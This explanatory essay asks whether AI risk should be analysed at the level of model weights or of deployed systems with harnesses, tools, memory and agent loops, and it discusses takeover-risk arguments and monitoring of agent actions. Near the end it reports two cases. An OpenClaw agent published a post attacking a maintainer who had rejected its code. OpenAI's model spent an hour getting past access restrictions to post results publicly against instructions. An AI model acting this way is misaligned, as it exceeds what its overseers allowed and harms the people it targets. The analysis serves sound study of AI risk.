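# Model weights versus deployed AI systems as the unit of risk analysis

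## What is a model file, and what has to be added before it does anything?

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude is a file of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. Together with a fixed calculation, the weights determine how the model turns a piece of text into a prediction of the text that comes next. Almost everyone who uses a model does so through a service built around it. The service's software prepares text for the model, collects the text that comes back, and then does something with it, such as showing it on a screen or running it as a command on a company's servers.

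People use "AI" to mean both the model file and the running service, so a statement about what an AI can or cannot do can easily be true of one and false of the other. The unit of analysis is the thing that a claim about risk is about. It could be the weights, one agent working on a task, the whole deployed system or the organisation that runs it. Choosing among them takes some knowledge of what the file contains and what engineers build around it.

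### The file

The French company Mistral announced a model called Large 4 on 6 October 2026. Exame's *Mistral lança modelo de IA focado em empresas* (2026), a Brazilian news report, cites Mistral's technical documentation in putting the model at 1.05 trillion parameters (the trained numbers). At 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, the file takes up about 2.1 terabytes. Using 8 bits reduces that to about 1.05 terabytes but makes the values less precise. Mistral's own page for the model lists a price and a context length but no parameter count, so these file sizes depend on the accuracy of Exame's report.

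The same arithmetic works for Mistral's older models. Mistral's card for Large 3, the predecessor, describes a language model of 673 billion parameters with a 2.5-billion-parameter component for images, in an 8-bit format, which comes to roughly 675 gigabytes. Running a model takes more memory than storing it. Mistral (2024) says Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters, needs about 297 gigabytes of graphics-chip memory at 16 bits per parameter and 75 gigabytes at 4 bits, while the weights alone would fill 246 and about 62 gigabytes. The extra fifth is presumably working space for the calculation.

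A two-terabyte model file fits on a portable drive, but it does nothing until someone loads it into a serving program on suitable hardware. Mistral supplies a command for launching a compressed version of Large 3 in one such program, vLLM. The command spreads the model over eight graphics chips, caps the amount of text the model can take in at once, and specifies how to load the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer (the component that converts text into numbers). The machine can accept requests once the model is loaded.

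Many people use a model without having its file. Customers can already send requests to a test version of Large 4 on Mistral's servers, but Mistral doesn't plan to publish the weights until 27 October, according to Exame, citing Reuters.

### One call

A call is one request to the model, which takes in text and computes a text output. The context is all the input text, including instructions, earlier messages and any documents.

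The tokenizer first cuts the context into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The serving program then runs the model's calculation on these numbers, largely multiplication and addition, with the weights as multipliers. Some models use only part of the file at each step. Large 4 is a "mixture of experts", a design that selects groups of parameters for each piece of text, and Exame reports that 49 billion parameters are active at a time, under 5 per cent of the total. The whole file must still be available, since the next token may need a different group.

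What comes out of the calculation is a list of scores, one for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, a setting the operator chooses. Suppose the context is "The capital of Australia is" and, for simplicity, the vocabulary contains only Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne, with scores of 5, 3 and 1. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 86.7, 11.7 and 1.6 per cent. At a temperature of 2, they are 66.5, 24.5 and 9.0 per cent.

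A separate sampling program then picks one token. It may always take the most likely token or draw at random according to the probabilities. With random draws, the hypothetical model above outputs the wrong city about 13 per cent of the time at the lower temperature and a third of the time at the higher one, even though the weights are identical. So even the error rate on a one-word answer depends partly on software outside the file.

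The serving program appends the chosen token to the context and repeats the calculation to get the next one. A 500-token answer takes about 500 rounds. The process stops when the sampling program picks a token that marks the end of the text, or when the answer reaches a length limit.

Throughout this process, the program reads the weights but never writes to them. It keeps intermediate results in working memory to avoid repeating calculations, but those are temporary, and an ordinary call leaves the file unchanged. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya, 2026), a survey of how engineers build agents from language models, makes the same distinction. Examples and instructions in a prompt have a temporary effect and "live entirely in the prompt", while permanent change comes from fine-tuning, which means further training. A company can save its users' conversations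 and train on them later, but somebody has to run that training as a separate process, and it produces a new set of weights.

### The parts around the file

Model weights, a serving program and a sampling program can together continue a text. Everything else people expect from an AI product comes from other components, which companies often build and announce separately.

The first addition is the prompt, the text that the model is to continue. In a product, it usually begins with a system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions. The prompt gives the system a task, so the same weights that could continue any text now translate a contract or play a patient maths tutor. Firms have begun to manage prompts as separate components. In July 2026, Mistral announced a service that stores versions of a customer's prompts and records who owns them.

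A chat interface lets a person hold a conversation with the model. It adds the person's message to a transcript, sends the transcript to the model and shows the reply. Because the model retains nothing between calls, the interface must resend the earlier exchanges every time, so the twentieth call in a conversation contains the previous nineteen exchanges. Mistral's prices for Large 4 reflect this kind of repetition. A million tokens of input cost $0.70 if the text is new and $0.07 if it is cached, meaning that the service has recently processed it. The interface is also a separate product from the model. Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023 and announced its chat service, Le Chat, five months later.

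A chat interface shows the model's output to a reader. A harness, which some developers call "scaffolding", is software that writes the model's prompts, reads its outputs and carries out the actions they specify. It can also put the result of an action into a new prompt and call the model again without a person typing in between. An instance is one running use of a model with its own context, and an agent is an instance that a harness runs in this kind of loop. The harness matters because, as Arunkumar and colleagues note, even recent model families in their basic chat form work turn by turn and do not keep a dependable record of a long task.

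What a harness can do depends on its tools, which are functions it can run at the model's request, such as a web search, a payment or a shell command (a text instruction to a computer's operating system). The harness lists the available functions in the prompt. To call one, the model outputs its name and the values to run it with, in an agreed format. The harness then runs the function and adds the result to the context. The model still produces only text, but the system can now look up today's exchange rate or delete a folder.

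Tool use depends on software outside the model file. To enable it for Large 3, an operator has to switch on two options in the serving software, as Mistral's launch command does. One of them selects the code that picks tool requests out of the model's output. Without these options, the same weights only generate text. The weights still matter, because training determines how reliably a model produces well-formed and sensible requests. Mistral describes Large 3 as fine-tuned for instruction tasks and suited to work as an agent. A harness gets little useful work out of a model that writes its requests badly, and how much a good harness adds to a given model has to be measured.

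Tools also change the effects of a model's mistakes. A model that invents a file name in a chat has written a false sentence. Arunkumar and colleagues point out that if a harness acts on the invented name, the result is a concrete failure, such as a change to the wrong file.

A memory store is a set of files or a database, outside the weights, that carries information from one call or session to later ones. The harness writes notes to the store, searches it later and copies what looks relevant into the context. A customer's complaint from March can then affect a reply in June, even though the weights have not changed. Mistral added a feature called Memories to Le Chat in September 2025, about a year and a half after the service launched.

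Arunkumar and colleagues put these parts into a compact notation, which makes it easy to see where the weights enter. At step $t$ the agent receives an observation $O_t$ of its surroundings. It then updates its memory, forms a plan $Z_t$ and chooses an action $A_t$:

$$M_t = \mu(M_{t-1}, O_t, Z_{t-1}, E_{t-1})$$

$$Z_t \sim P_\theta(Z_t \mid M_t, O_t), \qquad A_t \sim \pi_\theta(A_t \mid Z_t, M_t)$$

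$E_{t-1}$ is the feedback from the previous action, and the sign $\sim$ means that the system draws the plan or action from a probability distribution. The weights, $\theta$, appear in the formulas for the plan and the action but not in the memory update $\mu$. They have no time index because they stay fixed while memory, observation, plan and action change at every step. In practice, many harnesses call the model to summarise its own notes, which brings the weights into the memory update as well. The formulas still explain how an agent's behaviour can drift over weeks while its model remains exactly the same.

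Permissions determine which actions take effect. They include the accounts and passwords that the harness holds, the folders it can open, the sums it can spend and the steps that need a person's consent. For example, a payment tool can move money only once the operator has given it access to a bank account. Operators can also set limits where tools connect to the system. The Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for such connections, lets them keep a list of allowed tools and a log of their use. Mistral's connectors, which link its models to a customer's data and applications, can make an action wait for human approval.

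Safeguards can block outputs that the model would otherwise produce or stop actions that the harness would otherwise carry out. Some are in the weights, as when training makes a model refuse certain requests. Others are separate programs. For example, Shieldstral, a safety classifier that Mistral released in August 2026, is a 3-billion-parameter model that sorts content into harmful and harmless. An operator can run it alongside a larger model, but someone who copies only the larger model's file does not get it. It can be hard to tell from the outside which kind of safeguard a system is using. Exame reports that selected security specialists and public authorities will test a version of Large 4 with fewer moderation restrictions and greater cybersecurity capabilities. That version could differ in its weights, the software around them, or both.

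The last part is orchestration, which is software that starts several instances, divides work among them and combines their results. Many instances can share one set of weights, and a server can work on many contexts with a single loaded copy of the file. Arunkumar and colleagues describe several arrangements, including a chain, in which each agent passes its result to the next, a star, in which one coordinator hands out the work, and a mesh, in which the agents exchange messages directly. A system with orchestration can take on a job too large for one context, work on its pieces at the same time, and use one instance to check what another has written. Arunkumar and colleagues also describe a shift towards designs in which developers fix the permitted sequence of steps in advance and leave only local decisions to the models.

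Model, harness, tools, memory, permissions, safeguards and all running instances, taken together, make up the deployed system.

### Four configurations of the same weights

Suppose a wholesaler of kitchen equipment obtains the weights of a large open model. The firm could use them in four ways.

A developer could leave a model file on a disk, where it receives no calls and produces no outputs until someone loads it. An employee or a thief can copy the file, and anyone with the necessary hardware can load it or train it further.

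A company could run a chat product for its sales staff. An employee asks how to word a letter to a supplier, reads the answer and decides whether to send anything. The system has a prompt, an interface and perhaps a classifier that screens the replies, but no tools.

Or it could set up a scheduled agent with tools and memory. A timer starts the harness at two every morning. The agent reads the suppliers' new emails, compares their prices with the stock database and places orders of up to 500 euros. Larger orders need a manager's approval. The agent also saves notes on late deliveries for the following night.

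The fourth possibility is a fleet of such agents. An orchestration program starts 400 of them, one for each supplier. A coordinating instance divides the budget among them, and they all read from and write to the same memory store.

| Configuration | What runs besides the weights | What starts a call | What lasts after the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| File on a disk | Nothing | Nothing | No call takes place |
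| Chat product | Serving and sampling programs, prompt, chat interface, safeguards | A person's message | The transcript |
| Scheduled agent | The serving software and safeguards, plus a harness, tools, a memory store and permissions | A timer, then the result of each action | Notes, orders, sent emails |
| Fleet of agents | The same parts for many instances, plus orchestration | The orchestration program, a timer or another agent's message | A shared memory store and the combined effects of all the agents |

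The weights are identical in all four cases, so they would all have the same checksum, a short code that engineers compute from a file to detect any alteration. Yet only the scheduled agent and the fleet can place an order. The weights can also change while the rest of the system stays the same. If the wholesaler replaced them one afternoon with those of another company's model, the agent would still start at two the next morning with the same notes, supplier accounts and 500-euro limit.

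## What do people mean when they say that an AI only answers prompts?

People who say that an AI only answers prompts usually have a chat product in mind. Someone types a question, the model computes a reply, and nothing more happens until the person types again. This makes the AI seem unable to cause a disaster by itself.

The economist Noah Smith made this argument in *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (2023), published in his newsletter, Noahpinion, a few months after ChatGPT came out. Smith wrote that science-fiction AIs think all the time, which lets them decide when to act. Large language models (LLMs), the kind that ChatGPT runs on, "only fire up their processors when a human tells them to say stuff". He wrote that leaving one running all the time would be "pretty expensive", and he doubted that it would do anything except produce more text. He thought people act spontaneously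 because they constantly take in sights, sounds, conversations and their own thoughts, whereas a language model gets one narrow kind of input, at times that people choose.

Smith then considered several ways humanity might die out and asked whether a language model could cause each one. He thought nobody would sensibly let a chatbot's text decide whether to launch nuclear missiles, and he saw no way for a language model to command a robot. In his view, a model might teach terrorists to make a weapon, but only by repeating what they could find anyway through a determined search of the literature. It might also talk people into destroying themselves, but cults and despots can already do that. He also wrote that language models couldn't use a bank's systems unless people built and trained them to. That is a large exception, since companies now sell payment tools for this purpose.

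The point about expense is weaker now. At Mistral's current prices for Large 4, an agent that reads 20,000 tokens every minute, day and night, costs about $20 a day for input, or $2 if all of the input is cached. Output costs extra, but a small firm could probably afford the total. A system also doesn't have to run all the time to act without a person. For example, the kitchen wholesaler's ordering agent, described above, is idle for most of the day.

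Another version of the argument concerns what the prompt contributes to a model's abilities. It comes from a study by Lu and colleagues at the University of Bath and the Technical University of Darmstadt, announced in Bath's press release *AI poses no existential threat to humanity* (2024). The researchers tested "emergent abilities", meaning tasks that models can do although nobody trained them to. For example, a model can answer questions about social situations, which earlier researchers took as a sign that it had come to know about such situations. Lu and colleagues ran thousands of experiments according to the university, or 1,000 according to Tom's Guide's *Don’t worry AI won’t kill off humanity*. They attributed the apparent new abilities to in-context learning, in which a model works out how to do a task from a few examples in its prompt. They argued that in-context learning, memory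 and skill in language together explain what models can and can't do.

The university drew a much broader conclusion. It announced that because models cannot master new skills without explicit instruction, they remain "inherently controllable, predictable and safe" and pose no existential threat, although people can still misuse them. Harish Tayyar Madabushi, a co-author, dismissed the fear that a model would "go away and do something completely unexpected". Iryna Gurevych, who led the research, was more careful, saying that the results don't mean AI is no threat, only that the evidence doesn't support the emergence of the complex thinking skills that people associate with particular threats.

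The conclusion requires at least two assumptions beyond the finding. The first is that a person supplies the instructions. A harness can also add instructions, examples and the model's earlier output to a prompt, so a skill that depends on the prompt doesn't necessarily depend on a person. The second is that abilities of this kind will stay modest. The university called it highly unlikely that larger models would gain complex reasoning skills, but this was a forecast that experiments on the models of the time couldn't settle.

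Baum (2024), in *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, also arrived at a low estimate, but on different grounds. Seth Baum, a risk analyst, took from earlier literature seven characteristics that an AI might need to take over the world with catastrophic results. Six are capabilities: increasing its own intelligence, strategizing, manipulating people, hacking, developing technology and doing economically productive work. The seventh is having dangerous goals. He combined them in a simple model:

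$$R = P_T(C_1,\dots,C_6) \times P_K(C_7)$$

Here $R$ is the risk, $P_T$ is the probability that the AI could take over, and $P_K$ is the probability that a catastrophic takeover follows if it could. Baum did not put numbers into the formula. He compared each characteristic with published evidence about language models and found large gaps, above all in strategizing. He cites a test in which researchers asked GPT-4 for a sentence that still makes sense when its words are reversed, as "Alice likes Bob" does. GPT-4 failed, answering "We need both to survive". Baum judged the probability that the models of the time could take over to be low, perhaps very low, but not zero, since they might have undiscovered capabilities.

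This assessment depends on what models can do, so it has to change as they improve. Baum found, for example, that language models were useful tools for human hackers but would need further capabilities to carry out operations autonomously. That gap has narrowed. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. Baum had recommended watching for such changes. He also thought that language models might add to takeover risk mainly as components of broader AI systems, and called for more detailed analysis of those systems.

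### Four claims in one sentence

"It only answers prompts" can mean at least four things:

- (a) The model computes only when something calls it.
- (b) A person starts every call.
- (c) Nothing carries over from one call to the next.
- (d) The output is only text, which has no effect until a person acts on it.

Smith's remark about processors combines (a) and (b). His remark that language models only talk is a version of (d). The University of Bath's statement that models cannot learn independently is close to (c).

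Claim (a) is true of every language model and of ordinary software such as payroll programs, but it doesn't entail the other three. Only (a) is true of the wholesaler's ordering agent, whose model computes only when the harness calls it. Claim (b) is false because a timer and the results of earlier actions start the calls, (c) is false because the agent's notes last from one night to the next, and (d) is false because small orders go out without a manager's approval.

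The comforting conclusion depends on (b), (c) and (d). If a person starts every call, the system stops when people stop using it, and a person can't type fast enough to start thousands of calls an hour. If nothing carries over, the system can't pursue a plan for weeks, and an error in one conversation can't spread to the next. If the output is only text, somebody has a chance to read it before it does any damage. Even without these, (a) means that whoever controls the computers can stop the calls. That helps if they notice a problem in time, but it helps much less once other people have copies of the weights on their own machines.

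Which of these claims hold depends on the deployment, and a claim can be partly true. In a chat product, (b) and (d) hold, but the interface resends the transcript with every message, so (c) holds only between separate conversations, and only if the product has no memory feature. If a timer starts a model every night to summarise the news for a manager, (b) is false, but (d) is true as long as the manager reads the summary and decides what to do. When a programmer tells a coding agent to fix a bug, a person starts the first call and the harness may start the next hundred.

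Smith later drew a similar distinction in Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk* (2026), where he wrote that his old argument would still have been correct if he had said "chatbots" instead of "LLMs". A chatbot is a kind of user interface, while an LLM is an underlying technology that can do much more. He had missed that computer code is a language that models can learn and can write automatically from start to finish. He noted that code is even easier to learn than other languages because one can check whether it works. Smith thinks the most important advance was reinforcement learning with verifiers, which trains a model by rewarding it when an automatic check finds its answer correct. On his account, then, the weights changed as well as the software around them.

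He also became more worried about weapons. His post cites a study that used a difficult test on troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. Virologists with PhD-level training averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their own areas, while OpenAI's model o3 scored 43.8 per cent. Answering such questions is not the same as doing laboratory work, but the result is hard to reconcile with Smith's earlier comparison of models to search engines and with Bath's forecast about complex reasoning. He now mainly fears that a terrorist will remove a model's safeguards and have it design viruses and break into automated laboratories to make them. A person starts this process, so (b) is true of the first call, but that does little to reduce the risk if the software can do the rest.

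Several things still reassure him. Robots are fairly rudimentary, so for years AI will need people to act for it in the physical world. This is (d) limited to physical effects. He also thinks that AI needs algorithmic changes, such as long memory, before it can survive permanently without people. This is a narrower version of (c), and memory stores outside the weights already provide some of that memory. Finally, no company has a monopoly, so if one AI sabotaged the software in farm machinery, people could probably use another to repair it. This point has nothing to do with prompts. It depends on the AIs being independent enough not to fail together or collude, and Smith raises the possibility that they might.

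### Oracles, tools and agents

Researchers were arguing about question-answering AIs long before ChatGPT. LessWrong's *Oracle AI* credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with naming a superintelligent system that can only answer questions an "Oracle AI". Such a system would satisfy something like (d) by design. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom analysed ways of controlling an Oracle AI in *Thinking inside the box* (2012) and found that even this narrow approach presents "considerable challenges".

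An AI that only answers prompts still affects the people who read its answers. Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* summarises Bostrom's concerns about oracles, which are AIs that only answer questions. An oracle that aims to answer correctly might manipulate its users into asking easy questions, or try to make the world easier to predict. Even if the oracle is safe, somebody can misuse its answers.

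In a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, an AI risk research organisation now called MIRI, Holden Karnofsky suggested that an AI need not have aims. Karnofsky is a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a forum post, reproduces this part of his critique. His example was Google Maps, which he called a tool because it scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driving to the user. A tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. The tool then summarises the calculation for a person, whereas the agent executes the action. Programmers can choose which version of the second step to write, as long as they can separate it from the first.

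Karnofsky thought that people should picture general AI as a tool by default, because practically all existing software could run as one. He also responded to the objection that people in a race for power would build agents anyway. He said they would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety, and he thought the right response would be security measures to stop them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute disagreed that most software works by making suggestions. A computer reallocates its memory and a car adjusts its fuel mix without asking anyone. He also thought that Karnofsky's "summarise" step hid a hard problem. Suppose an AI proposes a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer. People might be unable to check the prediction. If the designers then make the AI choose explanations that people find understandable, it has to model its readers and select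 text for its effect on them, which brings back some of the dangers the tool was supposed to avoid.

Gwern's own argument is about incentives. Suppose a person's review takes up a share $h$ of the time needed for a task, and a better model does everything else $s$ times faster. By Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the whole task speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{h + (1-h)/s} < \frac{1}{h}$$

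If a person accounts for half of the delay in a trading system, no improvement to the software can make the system more than twice as fast. The faster the software gets, the more the system's owner gains by removing the person. Human reviewers may also stop being useful. Gwern gives the example of "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. By around 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided the games.

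He also argues that agents will be better at answering questions. An agent can choose which data to collect, how long to compute and when to consult outside software. It can also refrain from acting when that wouldn't help, so it should do at least as well as a tool, provided it has enough data to learn when to refrain. A system administrator described a simpler version of this process in a comment on Karnofsky's post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He would write a program that answers a question and, once it answered reliably, let it act with as little human input as possible.

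Karnofsky later changed his mind. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he wrote that he had once seen the distinction between tools and agents as a likely reason experts weren't concerned about AI risk. In a fuller account, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he explained that he hadn't seen AI researchers use the argument and that reinforcement learning seemed to make an effective agent easier to build than an effective tool. He still thought the tool approach had potential but saw a greater risk that it would prove infeasible.

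In 2023, a contributor to the forum discussion *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* credited Karnofsky with more or less foreseeing generative AI and Gwern with foreseeing the rush to turn it into agents. This still seems about right. ChatGPT began as a tool in Karnofsky's sense, and the separation he described exists in current systems, where the model outputs a request and the harness either displays it or runs it. But an operator can therefore turn a tool into an agent by changing the harness. Karnofsky was less accurate in expecting tools to give people a transparent view of the AI's reasoning, since Baum described language models in 2024 as effectively black boxes.

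Gwern's economic argument has held up best. By 2026 Smith was also writing on Noahpinion that economic forces would push people out of the loop wherever possible. It's harder to say whether agency makes models more intelligent. Early chatbots got much of their ability from predicting text, without taking any actions in the world, but Smith's account of coding suggests that reinforcement learning added a great deal.

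Yudkowsky was right that software often acts without asking. But participants in the 2023 discussion pointed out that ChatGPT usually interprets requests with common sense. They contrasted this with a 2017 thought experiment about AI risk, in which a machine told to fill a cauldron follows the instruction so literally that it causes a disaster. Nobody has tested Bostrom's or Yudkowsky's claims about systems far more intelligent than people.

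### When the tester wrote the prompt

When a model misbehaves in a test, critics often object that it did so only because the tester prompted it to. Baum makes a careful version of this point about a study by Perez and colleagues, who reported that language models produced text about goals such as avoiding shutdown and acquiring resources. In his view, this shows only that models can write such text in response to certain prompts. They may do so because it resembles their training data, without having the goals. New Atlas (2024), reporting on the Bath and Darmstadt study, went further and claimed that surprising behaviour can always be traced to a model's programming or instructions.

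Every output has a prompt, so if having a prompt were enough to dismiss a bad result, it would be enough to dismiss all of them. It would also rule out good results, because a model that refuses a dangerous request is responding to a prompt too. And tracing a surprising action to an instruction afterwards doesn't mean that anyone could have predicted it. A contributor to the 2023 discussion, citing a short story by Gwern, made the related point that a model could pick up agency and deception from its training data and act on them without any explicit instruction.

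Baum's distinction between writing about a goal and having one matters for predicting what a model will do in other situations, but less for assessing the damage in a particular case. If a model writes a command to delete a folder and the harness runs it, the folder is deleted whether or not the model had a goal.

Still, the objection is right that we can learn more from some prompts than from others. Suppose the wholesaler's agent lies to a supplier about a competitor's price. If its prompt was "Invent a lower offer from a competitor", the lie shows that the model follows dishonest instructions. If the prompt was "Get the lowest price, nothing else matters", the lie shows how the model behaves under pressure. If the prompt was only to order more saucepans, the lie is much more worrying. A tester can measure the effect of the pressure by running the same scenario with and without the sentence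 that applies it. That sentence accounts for most of the lying if removing it cuts lies from 80 per cent of runs to almost none, but not if it cuts them only to 60 per cent.

How typical the prompt is matters too. The overall rate of misbehaviour in a deployment is

$$r = \sum_p f(p)\,b(p)$$

where $f(p)$ is the share of calls that use prompt $p$ and $b(p)$ is the probability that the model misbehaves when it gets that prompt. A prompt that causes misbehaviour 80 per cent of the time but turns up in one call in a million adds 0.8 incidents per million calls. If the model misbehaves once in 10,000 calls on ordinary prompts, that adds about 100. So a dramatic result from a strange prompt may say little about everyday use, while a low rate on ordinary prompts can be serious in a busy system.

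But these frequencies aren't fixed. Someone who wants a model to misbehave can use the rare prompt in every call, so a test with that prompt is still good evidence about deliberate misuse. A prompt that would be odd in a chat product can also be routine for an agent. The wholesaler's agent reads emails from suppliers every night, and some suppliers will press it to order immediately or claim that a manager has already approved the purchase. Those sentences are part of the prompt even though nobody at the firm wrote them, so a realistic test of the agent would have to include them.

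## How does software keep a model acting when no person is prompting it?

An agent can keep working for hours after a person's last message because its harness calls the model in a loop.

### The agent loop

In pseudocode, the loop looks like this:

```
context = instructions + task + notes from memory

repeat:
    output = call the model on context
    action = the request contained in output
    if action is "finished": stop
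    if the permissions cover action: result = run the tool
    otherwise: result = "not allowed"
    context = context + output + result
    if the calls, time or money have run out: stop
```

Only the first line inside the loop uses the weights. The rest is ordinary code that usually runs on a different computer. *A basic systems architecture for AI agents that do autonomous research*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, distinguishes three machines. An inference server holds the weights and answers calls, a scaffold server runs the loop and stores the context, and an execution server runs the code the model writes. In a small setup, one machine may do two of these jobs. For example, when someone runs a Claude agent on a laptop, the loop and the agent's commands can both run there, while the weights stay in Anthropic's data centre.

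An operator can have the harness check an action before running it. Redwood Research explains that the harness can query a second, more trusted model about whether the action is safe, then run the action, send it to a person for review or discard it. If the agent asks for the user's input, the loop waits for an answer. Otherwise the basic loop ends when the agent declares the task complete or can't get any further. Because the stopping point depends largely on the model's output, the last line of the pseudocode adds a limit that doesn't depend on it.

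### Who writes the next prompt?

Each pass through the loop needs a prompt, and the new text in it can come from at least five sources:

- A person types a task or answers a question.
- A timer sends a standing instruction at set intervals.
- A tool returns a result, such as a web page, an error message or an incoming email, often in words that a stranger wrote.
- Another agent hands over part of a job or sends back its findings.
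- The model itself wrote the text earlier, as a plan, a summary or a note for the next day.

The weights process all of this the same way, as tokens in a context. In Hermes, an assistant from Nous Research, a user can write an instruction once, such as to check a piece of software every ten minutes. According to Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*, the harness then sends it as "a normal user turn" whenever the interval has passed and the conversation is idle. The message appears in the transcript as the user's, even if the user is asleep.

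A model in such a loop still only answers prompts, but people no longer write most of them.

### An inbox assistant over one day

Suppose a freelance translator sets up an AI assistant for her email. A timer runs it every 30 minutes. The assistant can read her mail, send replies to existing clients, and read and rewrite a file of notes.

At 9 a.m. a client has asked whether she can translate 3,000 words by Friday. The harness makes five calls:

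| Call | Input tokens | Output tokens | What the model requests | What the harness adds to the context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,600 | 50 | Open the notes | The notes (550 tokens) |
| 2 | 3,200 | 50 | Fetch new mail | Two emails (950 tokens) |
| 3 | 4,200 | 450 | Send a reply accepting the job | A confirmation and the client's details (150 tokens) |
| 4 | 4,800 | 350 | Save new notes | A confirmation (50 tokens) |
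| 5 | 5,200 | 100 | End the run | Nothing |
| Total | 20,000 | 1,000 | | |

The new notes include the line "Accepted Friday deadline. If the client hasn't sent the file by 3 p.m., send a reminder."

At 9.30 the harness starts again with an empty transcript. The model opens the notes, finds no new mail and ends the run. The same thing happens for several hours. At 3 p.m. an instruction in the notes is due, and the client's file is not in the inbox. The assistant sends a reminder and updates the note to say so. By 3.30 the file has arrived, so the assistant records the job and messages the translator about it.

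Nobody asked for a reminder at 3 p.m.; the timer started the run, and the instruction came from text the model had written six hours earlier. If each of the timer's 48 daily runs took five calls, the assistant would make 240 calls a day, 48 started by the timer and 192 by tool results. If the translator also sent it ten messages a day, each leading to five calls, she would start 10 of the 290 calls, or about 3 per cent.

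The cost is easy to work out. The following prices are illustrative: $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. If every waking used as many tokens as the one at 9 a.m., then

$$48 \times 20{,}000 = 960{,}000 \text{ input tokens} \rightarrow \$1.92$$

$$48 \times 1{,}000 = 48{,}000 \text{ output tokens} \rightarrow \$0.48$$

That makes $2.40 a day, or about $72 a month. Actual prices vary a lot between models. At Mistral's current price for Large 4, the input would cost 67 cents a day rather than $1.92.

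The number of calls in a run matters even more than the price, because each call resends everything that came before. If the context starts at $c$ tokens and grows by $g$ tokens per call, then $n$ calls use

$$N = nc + g\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

input tokens. With $c = 2{,}600$ and $g = 650$, which is about what the assistant uses, five calls take 19,500 tokens and fifty take 926,250. Ten times as many calls cost nearly fifty times as much, or $1.85 for a single waking. Caching reduces the price of the repeated text, and many harnesses also replace old parts of the transcript with a summary.

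Noah Smith's 2023 argument about expense applies better to a model that writes continuously than to one that runs at intervals. At 50 tokens a second, a model would produce 4.32 million tokens a day. This would cost $43 at the prices above, about 18 times as much as the inbox assistant.

### OpenClaw, a real always-on assistant

OpenClaw is a free, open-source assistant that people install on their own computer or a rented server and talk to through WhatsApp, Telegram or another chat app. The programmer Peter Steinberger released the first version in November 2025. The project was called Clawdbot, then Moltbot, and became OpenClaw at the end of January 2026. By then it had more than 114,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub, as Simon Willison noted in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (2026).

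OpenClaw is a harness with no weights of its own. The owner connects it to a model, which can be a commercial one such as Claude or a small one on the same computer. The owner can change the model later without losing the assistant's notes or schedule. OpenClaw also needs a machine that stays on, as freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* points out.

The scheduled wake-up is called a heartbeat. By default it happens every 30 minutes, or every hour with some types of Anthropic login. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, the harness sends a fixed text as the user's message, with instructions to follow the agent's checklist, if it has one, and to reply with a set code if nothing needs attention. The harness doesn't forward that code, so the owner hears only about what the agent flags. The chat history hides the wake-up messages, but the transcript can still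 contain them.

The agent can replace its whole checklist during a heartbeat, and so rewrite part of the prompt for every later heartbeat. If the checklist exists but is blank, the harness skips the model call to save money. If there is no checklist, the harness makes the call and leaves the model to decide what to do.

A new installation is fairly passive. The default text warns the agent not to infer tasks from old conversations, and an owner who wants regular inbox checks has to set them up. Earlier versions seem to have been less passive. In an unofficial copy of the documentation from January, OpenClaw's *Heartbeat (Gateway)* (2026), the default text told the agent to "consider outstanding tasks" and to check up on its human sometimes during the day. A few words in a configuration file can therefore change how much initiative the same model takes, for everyone who keeps the default.

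Events other than the heartbeat can also start a run. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* lists webhooks, which are requests that other internet services send when something happens. A command that the agent left running in the background can also start a new run when it finishes, even if the owner has set the heartbeat interval to zero. The owner has to change a different setting to stop those runs. Another version of the documentation describes an optional feature that infers follow-ups from conversation. If the user mentions an interview tomorrow, OpenClaw can schedule a question about how it went.

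OpenClaw estimates that each heartbeat uses about 100,000 tokens with the full conversation history and 2,000 to 5,000 without it. At the illustrative input price of $2 per million tokens, 48 heartbeats a day would cost $9.60 with the history and between 19 and 48 cents without it. The inbox assistant's $1.92 falls between the two.

The documentation describes how the software should behave, but a case from early 2026 gives some idea of what people do with it. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain a popular program for drawing charts, rejected a code change from an account that was apparently an OpenClaw agent. The account replied with a link to a blog post it had published accusing Shambaugh of prejudice (Willison, 2026). The agent's owner may have encouraged this, so the case is weak evidence about what the model would do unprompted. But Shambaugh had only closed a request on a website, and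 his decision evidently became part of the agent's next prompt even though he didn't intend to instruct an AI.

### OpenAI's long-running model

A timer is one way to keep an agent going. Another is to train a model to persist with a single task for hours or days. OpenAI built such a model for internal use, and it disproved a geometry conjecture posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes what else the model did.

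In one internal evaluation, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but under the contest's instructions, entrants submit results on GitHub as a pull request, a proposed change to a project's code. The model spent an hour getting past restrictions on outside access and then opened a pull request in the public project. Earlier models had given up on this step.

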